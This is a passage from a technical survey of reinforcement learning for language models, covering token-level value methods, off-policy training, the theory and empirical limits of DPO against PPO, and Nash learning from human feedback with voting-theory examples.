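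TBRM computes one error for each response, and that error multiplies every token's gradient equally, as the score does in REINFORCE. Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, therefore seems to overstate what TBRM does by describing it as turning a final reward into dense supervision of individual tokens.

Li combined TBRM with leave-one-out baselines on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. From each response's error, Li subtracted the average error of the other responses to the same prompt. V(x) is the same for all of these responses, so the subtraction cancels it, and Li kept a small share of the original loss to train it. The change made training steadier and raised accuracy on sampled training responses from 61% to 73%. On test problems, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 74% to 84%,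 but accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 55% to 56%. The experiment covered one small arithmetic task, so it is weak evidence of how well TBRM would work on larger models.

The survey lists other ways to train the language model itself on values. Q-SFT rewrites Q-learning as modified supervised fine-tuning, in which token probabilities encode the values. ShiQ uses rewards from several steps ahead, which helps with the long delay before the final score.

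### Leaving the model fixed and steering its choices

A developer can also keep the language model's weights fixed and train a separate value network. At each position, the system adds Q(s, a)/β to the model's logit for token a and samples from the adjusted probabilities. This applies the formula for π* directly. In the example, after a, adding 2 to the logit for c and 0 to the logit for d raises the probability of c from 0.5 to 0.881.

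Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) learns its Q-function from a fixed set of stored responses. The survey describes its updates as conservative, a standard precaution against overvaluing tokens that the data don't contain. Q♯ (Q-sharp) learns the distribution of future rewards and not just their average. This is useful because, in text generation, V* can be written without any reference to the optimal policy:

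V*(s) = β log E[exp(r(x, y) / β)], averaged over the frozen model's own completions of s

The frozen model in the example earns 2 or 0 with equal probability after a, so this formula again gives 1.434. A value network can therefore learn from completed responses by ordinary prediction, without bootstrapping from its own estimates.

Controlled decoding and value-augmented sampling instead use the frozen model's average reward from each point. That average is 1 after both a and b, so these methods would start with a only half the time and then correctly favour c. Their objective in the example would be 1.217, compared with the optimum of 1.240. This approximation lets a user adjust the strength of steering without retraining, because the average reward doesn't depend on β. V* does depend on β. After a, it is 1.434 at β = 1 and 1.931 at β = 0.1.

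Steering suits developers who can't retrain a model, or who want one model to serve different preferences, but the value network has to run every time the model generates text. A network that outputs values for the whole vocabulary needs one extra pass per token. A network that scores only one text at a time needs a separate evaluation for each candidate token, so in practice the system would have to consider only a short list of likely tokens.

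### Can these methods reuse old data?

In theory, the main advantage of value-based learning is that it can use data that didn't come from the current policy, because the Bellman equation for the best policy holds for every response, regardless of its source. For this reason, robot and game experiments routinely train on stored experience. But the best-known trials with language models haven't tested this advantage. The KLQ and TBRM experiments both used fresh responses, and Brown and colleagues left off-policy training to future work.

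Yuan, Chen and colleagues prove that TBRM can approach the optimal policy using data from any other policy. The guarantee weakens as the data become less representative of the partial texts and next tokens that the learned policies would produce. They stress that the mismatch is measured state by state, not over whole responses. In a single reply this distinction makes little difference, because the state at the last token contains the whole response so far. Yuan and Xie, who both worked on TBRM, later made the related point that when the state is a history of actions, the number of histories to cover grows exponentially with length.

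A more direct test came from Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Their method, OAPL, works with whole responses and learns no values for individual tokens. An older copy of the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the best achievable value for the prompt is estimated as

V̂(x) = β log(the group's average of exp(r / β))

Training then fits β log(π/π_old) to r − V̂(x) by least squares, with no importance ratios or clipping. In the example, a group containing each response once gives the correct value, 1.240. A group of ad, ad, bc and bd gives 0.62, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the group includes a high-scoring response.

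OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance ratios on three sets of competition mathematics problems. In coding, a model trained with OAPL matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with an adjusted GRPO, using about a third as many generated responses. The copy of the model that generated the responses was up to about 400 gradient updates behind the policy being trained. DeepCoder came from another team's training run, so the algorithm may not explain the whole reduction in responses. Even so, the results are good evidence that regression towards an optimal value can work with much older data than policy gradients usually do.

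Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters, with a squared loss that Ritter and colleagues place in the same family, though it subtracts a group baseline instead of estimating V*. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) argues that such losses work without importance ratios because the policy they optimise toward is more cautious than their formulas suggest, especially on responses with large advantages. It also finds that these losses are sensitive to how the advantage is normalised, and that a small change in the baseline can shift training into a different regime.

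Old responses can also be useful without learned action values. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, stored responses with large advantages, discarded them after a set number of training steps, and mixed the rest with fresh ones. This method outperformed both ordinary GRPO and simpler replay on five mathematics benchmarks at three model sizes. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that rerunning the original algorithm on its archived responses generally makes training collapse, but that fitting the starting model to those responses in their original order, including incorrect ones, matches the performance of the original run. However, reinforcement learning had already improved the policy that produced the archive, so this approach still depends on an earlier run with fresh samples.

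All of these 2026 tests used mathematics, code or puzzles, which suit verifiable rewards. OAPL would need to be changed for preference training, because it measures its KL penalty from the latest sampling policy rather than a fixed reference. If every round reached its optimum, ten rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. The probability of ac in the two-token example would then exceed 0.999, and a policy that far from its reference depends heavily on the reward model being right.

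## Is direct preference optimisation policy learning or value learning?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on recorded comparisons, without a reward model, a critic or newly sampled responses. It is policy learning in the sense used here because it adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. It isn't a policy-gradient method, though, because it fits human choices by maximum likelihood instead of estimating how to raise an average reward. If training finds the exact optimum, the token probabilities also encode the best policy's action values, so there is a case for calling DPO value learning too. The strength of that case depends on how close real training comes to the optimum.

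### Putting the policy in the reward model's place

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x), the term that nobody can compute, cancels:

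P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π⋆(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π⋆(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

The chance of each human choice now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference policy. DPO puts the policy in training, π, where π⋆ stands and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β log(π/π_ref), known as the implicit reward. In the two-token example with β = 1, the optimal policy has implicit rewards of 0.760 for ac, −1.240 for ad and −0.240 for bc and bd. Each is the true reward minus 1.240, so the differences between them are correct, and ac is still preferred to ad 88% of the time.

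Direct preference optimisation needs only the policy and a frozen reference policy during training. For models with 7 billion parameters, these take about 126 gigabytes of memory by the earlier estimate, half of what PPO needs for four separate models. The responses never change, so developers can also compute the reference probabilities once and then unload the reference policy.

Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, each comparison moves the parameters in the direction

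β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · ∇(log π(y_w) − log π(y_l))

The winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. The weight σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the loser is preferred. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 when the winner's implicit reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

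P3O, the pairwise policy-gradient method, moves the parameters in the same direction as DPO but with a different weight. If many people judge the same pair, DPO's average update is proportional to σ(true reward gap) − σ(implicit reward gap). When the reward includes the KL penalty, P3O's update is proportional to the true gap minus the implicit gap. Both updates are zero at the optimal policy. The larger difference is that P3O's pairs come from the current policy, while DPO's come from a fixed dataset.

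### The same loss, one token at a time

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss again, treating each token as an action. The soft Bellman equation implies that the optimal policy satisfies

β log(π⋆(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of token a. Summing the log-ratios over a response cancels every intermediate value, as in TBRM, and leaves r(x, y) − V⋆(x). Since V⋆(x) equals β log Z(x), it cancels as before when two responses are compared.

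The example confirms this. The values of V⋆ were 1.240 at the start, 1.434 after a and 1 after b.

| Response | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, second token | Sum | Reward − 1.240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| ad | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | −1.240 |
| bc | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | −0.240 |
| bd | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | −0.240 |

Although ad is the worst of the four responses, a gets positive credit in it and d gets all the negative credit, because the optimal policy would usually follow a with c.

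DPO achieves this without bootstrapping or comparing values at neighbouring positions. Once all four response probabilities are right, only one set of token probabilities can produce them.

### Does training find the right credit?

Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is optimal for some reward function. We can therefore read even a badly trained model's probabilities as action values. The derivation shows that exactly minimising the loss gives each token its optimal advantage if the policy can represent the optimum and the comparisons determine every reward up to a constant.

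With less data, DPO can give a token credit of the wrong sign. Suppose the dataset compares only ad with bc, and bc wins 73% of the time. If training starts from the uniform policy, with a separate parameter for each choice of token, and uses small gradient descent steps, it stops when bc is 2.7 times as likely as ad. The probability of a has then fallen from 0.50 to about 0.34, although its optimal value is 0.61. A reward model trained on these comparisons would also lack data on ac, so the problem comes more from the data than from DPO.

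*From r to Q* offers a few examples as direct evidence of credit assignment. In one, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters changed mainly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but a few examples don't show how often DPO assigns credit correctly.

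### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that people preferred. The loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so it can fall while both become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that we should expect some decline even at the optimum. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference policy's responses, equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the example, the average is −0.240, and the probability of bc falls from 0.25 to 0.197 even though people prefer it to ad.

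Developers commonly produce the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Those responses are then typical of the reference policy, so on average they must lose probability. At the true optimum, that probability goes to better responses, such as ac. If the dataset contains no better responses, the loss function does not determine where the probability goes.

### Responses missing from the data

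*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The reference policy generates y₁ or y₂ with equal probability and never generates y₃. The dataset has one comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. Any policy that never generates y₂ minimises the DPO loss, including one that generates y₃ 90% of the time. The optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective never generates y₃, because the reference policy never does.

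The case proves that the loss permits such a policy, but not that training leads to one. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise the score of y₁, lower that of y₂ and leave that of y₃ unchanged. In a neural network, however, changing the probability of one response also changes others. When Xu and colleagues used DPO to train small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, the probability of one response that was not in the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23.

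The reward model in that test also overrated some responses missing from the dataset, but PPO still kept them unlikely. PPO samples from the current policy, so its KL penalty applies to any responses the policy starts producing, whereas DPO measures departures from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe a related 2024 counterexample by Song and colleagues, in which an implicit reward is close to the true reward but its corresponding policy is far from the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues add that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce that implicit reward.

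A safety experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the mismatch matters for real language models. They took a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it with DPO on a separate dataset of safety comparisons. Only 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before applying DPO raised this to 71.8%. Generating new responses, labelling them with a reward model and repeating DPO for four rounds raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO. But PPO's responses were much more helpful, scoring 4.47 on a separate reward model, compared with −2.96 for repeated DPO.

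### When the models are too limited

DPO can make the best response less likely even with unlimited, error-free data. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ. The response probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so increasing θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first wins 73% of them, so DPO increases θ to match that rate.

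With β = 10, θ rises from 0 to 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. Maximising the penalised reward would make θ negative and raise the average to 2.02. DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction if the dataset had compared all three pairs equally often. A real language model has billions of parameters, but the number of possible responses is far larger. Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, whose extra variables absorb rewards that the policy cannot represent, and report that it did better than DPO on held-out human preferences.

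Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when DPO differs from reward-based RLHF, meaning a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the results are:

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach the optimum |
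| Yes | No | Reward-based RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

Experiments with a 774-million-parameter model fit this pattern. Reward-based RLHF did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was restricted. These runs used online DPO, which compares new responses from the current policy, so new responses did not make up for a policy that was too limited.

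A limited policy may be the more common problem. The reward model only has to score finished responses, while a DPO policy has to match Q⋆ at every token, and Q⋆ combines the reward with what the reference policy is likely to write next. Matching Q⋆ at every token gives DPO its token-level credit, but it also makes the function harder to learn.

A harder function can also take more data to learn. Shi and colleagues study a two-token task in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks like k log d / n and DPO's like d / n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is roughly 69/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants. Achieving the faster rate requires searching over small sets of features, which is generally impractical. The practical alternative has a weaker guarantee, no better than DPO's rate at the dataset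 sizes that the proof covers. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, however, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

### DPO against PPO

The original 2023 experiments favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues reported that GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On writing positive film reviews, DPO also earned more reward at every distance from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues attribute the film-review result to a weak reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also outperformed a version of PPO that trained on the true reward.

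Two studies in 2024 reversed the ranking. Xu and colleagues improved PPO with larger batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems before reinforcement learning, 18.0% after basic PPO and 44.4% after the improved version. GPT-4 judged the improved PPO better than DPO in 42% of dialogue comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied.

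On harder programming contests, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and DPO solved none. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless code, so the result reflects a breakdown in training and is weak evidence of the usual gap between the two methods.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five preference datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO led by 0.7 points overall and by 2.9 in coding, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from one dataset, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method, since DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets.

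### Offline, semi-online and online training

PPO has a different loss from DPO and also trains on fresh responses, so these comparisons changed two things at once. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by running DPO while varying how recently the responses were sampled. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model. Online DPO sampled from the current policy at every update, and semi-online DPO refreshed the sampling model every 5, 10 or 100 updates. All runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

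For mathematics, an automatic check supplied the labels. For chat, a reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a language model as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
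| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Using fresh responses made more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. In mathematics, responses up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones, but chat training became unstable when responses were refreshed only every 100 updates. Semi-online training can save time because developers can generate many responses in parallel while the policy trains. Repeated rounds of DPO can also approximate a Nash policy, although the labels in these experiments came from a single reward score.

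Online DPO gives up much of the original method's simplicity because it has to generate text during training and needs a labeller, usually a reward model, for the new pairs. It still needs no critic and uses only two responses per update. It can also damage other abilities. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while a mixture of chat and mathematics raised it to 57.3%.

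Changing the DPO loss seems to matter less than changing the data. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested 19 alternative losses on school mathematics, with five runs each of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None was significantly better than DPO, but the best scored 4.1 points higher, so the test could have missed real gains of a few points. An online method related to GRPO scored 58.0%, against 49.1% for DPO. That lead disappeared on harder mathematics problems, where five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. The training pairs were the model's own attempts at the problems, so the results may not carry over to human preferences.

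Online DPO doesn't always outperform offline DPO. *CroCo* (2026) compared the two on a 9-billion-parameter European model and tested it on Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved the average by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes this to online training exploiting the biases of a reward model built separately from the policy, whereas offline training uses that model only once, to label the data. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model, and in their experiments online training was clearly better. The results more likely differ because one reward model scored its text more reliably than the other.

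## What does Nash learning optimise, and when does that differ from maximising a reward?

Unlike reward-based RLHF and DPO, Nash learning does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then searching for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent.

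### A model of comparisons

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and gives P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Munos and colleagues built theirs from a language model prompted to choose the better of two summaries. They converted one of the model's output numbers into a probability and trained the model on human choices with the loss −log P(y_w ≻ y_l), where y_w is the summary the person preferred and y_l is the other.

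These probabilities only have to satisfy the rule that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one. For three responses, a reward model has two free numbers, the differences between scores, while a preference model has three, one per pair. The extra number allows preferences to form a cycle. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that several preference models in use don't guarantee that the two probabilities add up to one. A model that favours whichever response comes first would break this rule, but developers can fix this by running the model on both orders and averaging the probabilities it gives for each response.

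In the summarisation experiments by Munos and colleagues, a preference model with 3 billion parameters matched about 78% of human choices in the test set, and a reward model of the same size matched about 76%. This small gain may come from the preference model processing both summaries together, so it is weak evidence about whether the choices contained cycles.

### The policy that no rival beats

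The win rate of one policy against another, P(π ≻ π′), is the average of P(y ≻ y′) when π writes y and π′ writes y′. Nash learning seeks

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′

Nash learning looks for the policy with the highest win rate against whichever rival beats it most often. This defines a game in which two players each pick a policy. The game is constant-sum because the two win rates always add up to one, and symmetric because both players have the same options and the same rule for winning.

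Because the game is symmetric, the best guarantee is exactly one half. A rival can always copy a policy, so no policy can guarantee more than half. A player who sees the opponent's policy before choosing can also copy it, and so can always get at least half. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that a player who can randomise loses nothing by choosing first. Some policy therefore guarantees half. This is a Nash policy, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching.

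A response that beats every other in head-to-head majorities is called a Condorcet winner, and if there is one, the Nash policy always writes it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, barring ties, a Nash policy always writes the same response only when there is a Condorcet winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model there always is one, the response with the highest score. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning and reward maximisation would therefore both produce a policy that always writes ac in the two-token example.

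### What the KL penalty changes

With the penalty, the payoff to π becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

At equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself. Finding a best reply to a fixed rival is an ordinary penalised-reward problem in which the reward is the win rate, so the formula for the optimal policy applies:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / β) / Z

The policy now appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve for it, usually by repeated updates, even when there are few enough responses to sum over.

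Only one policy can satisfy this formula. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both did. Take the logarithm of each formula, subtract one from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over all responses. The result is

KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) = [P(π₁ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁)] / β

The first two win rates are each one half and the last two add up to one, so the right-hand side is zero. A divergence is zero only between identical policies, so π₁ and π₂ are the same. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with a more general version of this argument.

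Without the penalty, a game can have many Nash policies. For example, if two responses are interchangeable, the policy can split their combined probability between them in any way. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider it typical for preference games to have infinitely many equilibria. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) finds that which equilibrium is reached depends on the algorithm.

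Uniqueness comes with a weaker guarantee. A rival policy might beat the Nash policy more than half the time, but only if the rival is further from the reference policy than the Nash policy is.

### Three kinds of people and three responses

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary population of three types of people. Type 1 people always prefer response 2 to response 1, type 2 people always prefer response 1 to response 3, and type 3 people always prefer response 3 to response 2. On every other pair, all three types choose at random. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

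With ε = 0.1, the shares are 0.233, 0.383 and 0.383. Response 2 beats response 1 with probability 0.233 + 0.5 × 0.767 = 0.617. By the same calculation, response 1 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 2, each with probability 0.692, so the public's preferences form a cycle.

If a Nash policy uses all three responses, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, each must win exactly half its comparisons against the mixture. Otherwise, a rival could beat the mixture by always giving a response that won more than half. Response 1's win rate is 0.117 below half against response 2 and 0.192 above half against response 3, so 0.117 · p₂ = 0.192 · p₃. The condition for response 3 is 0.192 · p₂ = 0.192 · p₁. Since the probabilities sum to 1, p₁ and p₂ are 0.383 and p₃ is 0.233.

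A Bradley-Terry reward model can't represent the cycle. Fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, it gives response 1 a score of about 0.10, response 2 a score of −0.10 and response 3 a score of 0. It therefore predicts that 55% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, when 62% prefer response 2. Maximising this reward without a penalty means always writing response 1. A small change in the public can reverse that choice:

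| ε | Average win rates of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Highest reward | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.538, 0.463, 0.500 | Always 1 | 0.383, 0.383, 0.233 |
| 0.01 | 0.504, 0.496, 0.500 | Always 1 | 0.338, 0.338, 0.323 |
| −0.01 | 0.496, 0.504, 0.500 | Always 2 | 0.328, 0.328, 0.343 |
| −0.1 | 0.463, 0.538, 0.500 | Always 2 | 0.283, 0.283, 0.433 |

Munos and colleagues consider this an advantage of Nash learning, whose policy changes smoothly while the reward-maximising policy jumps. But standard RLHF includes a KL penalty, which weakens the contrast by smoothing the jump. With β = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy, the probability of response 1 would be 0.87 at ε = 0.1, 0.40 at ε = 0.01 and 0.27 at ε = −0.01. An unpenalised Nash policy can also jump. With only two responses, it always produces the one that the majority prefers, and it switches completely when the majority does.

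### Two ways of counting votes

Both methods correspond to known voting rules. When a reward model fits its data as well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate against the pool that supplied the comparisons equals the observed one. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted averages, so the scores rank responses by average win rate. If the pairs are sampled uniformly, this ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) credits the link to a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

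The Nash policy corresponds to a maximal lottery, a rule that picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it in a majority comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves this correspondence and recommends the rule because reward-based training can return an option that most people reject.

Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with five labellers who rank three responses from best to worst. Two rank them 1, 2, 3, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the Nash policy always outputs it. Response 1 beats response 2 unanimously and gets two of the five votes against response 3, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for response 3. The reward model therefore scores response 1 highest. This isn't obviously a mistake, because everyone ranks response 1 first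 or second, while two of the five rank response 3 last.

A clearer fault of the Borda count is that it depends on which responses are in the pool. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of response 2 to the three-response example with ε = 0.1. Response 3, which does well against response 2, now has the highest average win rate (0.548, counting its comparison with itself) and replaces response 1 as the response with the highest reward. The Nash policy still gives response 1 a probability of 0.383 and response 3 a probability of 0.233, and the two copies of response 2 share the rest. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that adding a near-copy should never make a difference. Near-copies are common in language model data because a model often gives the same answer in slightly different words.

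Munos and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses people compared. An ideal preference model doesn't have this problem, because the probability that people prefer y to y′ is the same however often the pair comes up, but a real model still learns rare pairs badly.

### Disagreement even when scores exist

Munos and colleagues also claim that the two objectives can favour different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. In their example, three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Without constraints, both methods produce a policy that always writes response 2. But if the policy must write response 1 twice as often as response 2, mixing those two earns an average reward of 0.73, while always writing response 3 earns 0.69, so reward maximisation chooses the mixture. Nash learning chooses response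 3, which wins 67% of comparisons with response 1 and 18% with response 2, and therefore 50.5% against the mixture.

A result from Shi, Liu and colleagues helps explain why the claim is correct. If we replace the win probability P in the game's payoff with its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), the payoff under Bradley-Terry equals r(y) − r(y′). The rival's response then no longer affects which y is best, and the game reduces to maximising average reward. The original game therefore averages win probabilities rather than rewards. A large lead in score counts in full towards average reward, but it can't raise the win probability above 100%.

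Like the constraint in that example, a KL penalty stops the policy from settling on one best response. In the two-token example, a Nash policy with β = 0.22 gives ac a probability of 0.534, the same as the reward-based policy with β = 1. The Nash policy gives ad 0.082, compared with 0.072 under the reward-based policy, and gives bc and bd 0.192 each, compared with 0.197. Differences this small would be hard to detect in training. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the choice of objective probably matters less than the choice of β.

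### How often do preferences form cycles?

A group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do. If a third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 3, 1 and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2, then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by two to one. Nash learning therefore doesn't depend on whether individuals have cyclic preferences, which has been in dispute since at least the 1960s.

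There is little evidence that this happens with language model responses. Chen, Zhou and colleagues cite a 1954 study by May for cycles in pooled human choices, and Liu, Long and colleagues cite a 2001 study of real-world data. Both studies predate language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests preference models on hundreds of cycles, but it constructs them by switching criteria between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness. This shows how a cycle could arise, but not how often one does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports cycles in the choices of language models and explains them as a mixture of several consistent rankings. This is relevant where a model supplies the preference labels, but it isn't evidence about people.

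The theoretical case looks much stronger. Liu, Long and colleagues drew random shares for the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of draws produced a cycle. They also proved that, with three or more labellers who rank responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three labellers and n responses. Both results hold even when some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences are bounded.

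However, these theorems describe small panels of labellers. In the model that allows for popularity, each response i has a weight λᵢ, and a labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to their weights. The chance that a labeller ranks response i above response j is then λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with scores of log λ. The population's preferences therefore have no cycles, and a reward model could represent them perfectly. Cycles appear in the panel because the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of responses grows, so some of the panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance. A preference model trained on many people's choices would average out most of this noise.

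Many cycles would also make no difference to the Nash policy. Liu, Long and colleagues describe four responses, three of which form a cycle while the fourth narrowly beats each of them, so the Nash policy always writes the fourth. More generally, barring ties, a Nash policy without a penalty uses only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. None of these studies measures how often the best responses form a cycle, which is what matters here. Cycles may well be more common among the best responses than among others, because people tend to be closely divided over good answers and a small shift can then reverse a majority.

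### Does a random mixture serve a divided public?

Munos and colleagues argue that a near-even mixture reflects the diversity of the three types better than a single response. Liu, Long and colleagues also describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences.

The example gives reasons for doubt. The public is indifferent between the Nash mixture and always writing response 1, because response 1, like every response in the mixture, wins half the time against the mixture. The mixture does protect against a rival. Always writing response 2 would win 62% of the time against always writing response 1, but it only ties with the mixture.

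The probabilities also aren't proportional to how many people favour each response. When ε falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the share of the public that prefers response 2 to response 1 grows from 23% to 43%. Yet the probability of response 2 falls from 0.383 to 0.283, and the probability of response 3, about which these people have no opinion, rises from 0.233 to 0.433. This happens because, in a cycle, strengthening one response's victory over another raises the probability of the third.

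People can also disagree without their majority preferences forming a cycle. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, an unpenalised Nash policy never produces the response the other 40% prefer. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that changing the payoff can't fix this, because no smooth function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy designed to reflect the full range of opinion, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds. But they also show that Nash learning finds the Condorcet winner, if there is one, as long as the preference model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair, even if its probabilities are badly off.

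Randomising also chooses each user's response without regard to their type. If the prompt or earlier conversation reveals the type, a policy from either method can give each user the answer they prefer, because it depends on the prompt. Randomising is therefore most defensible where the system can't tell users apart.

### Average satisfaction

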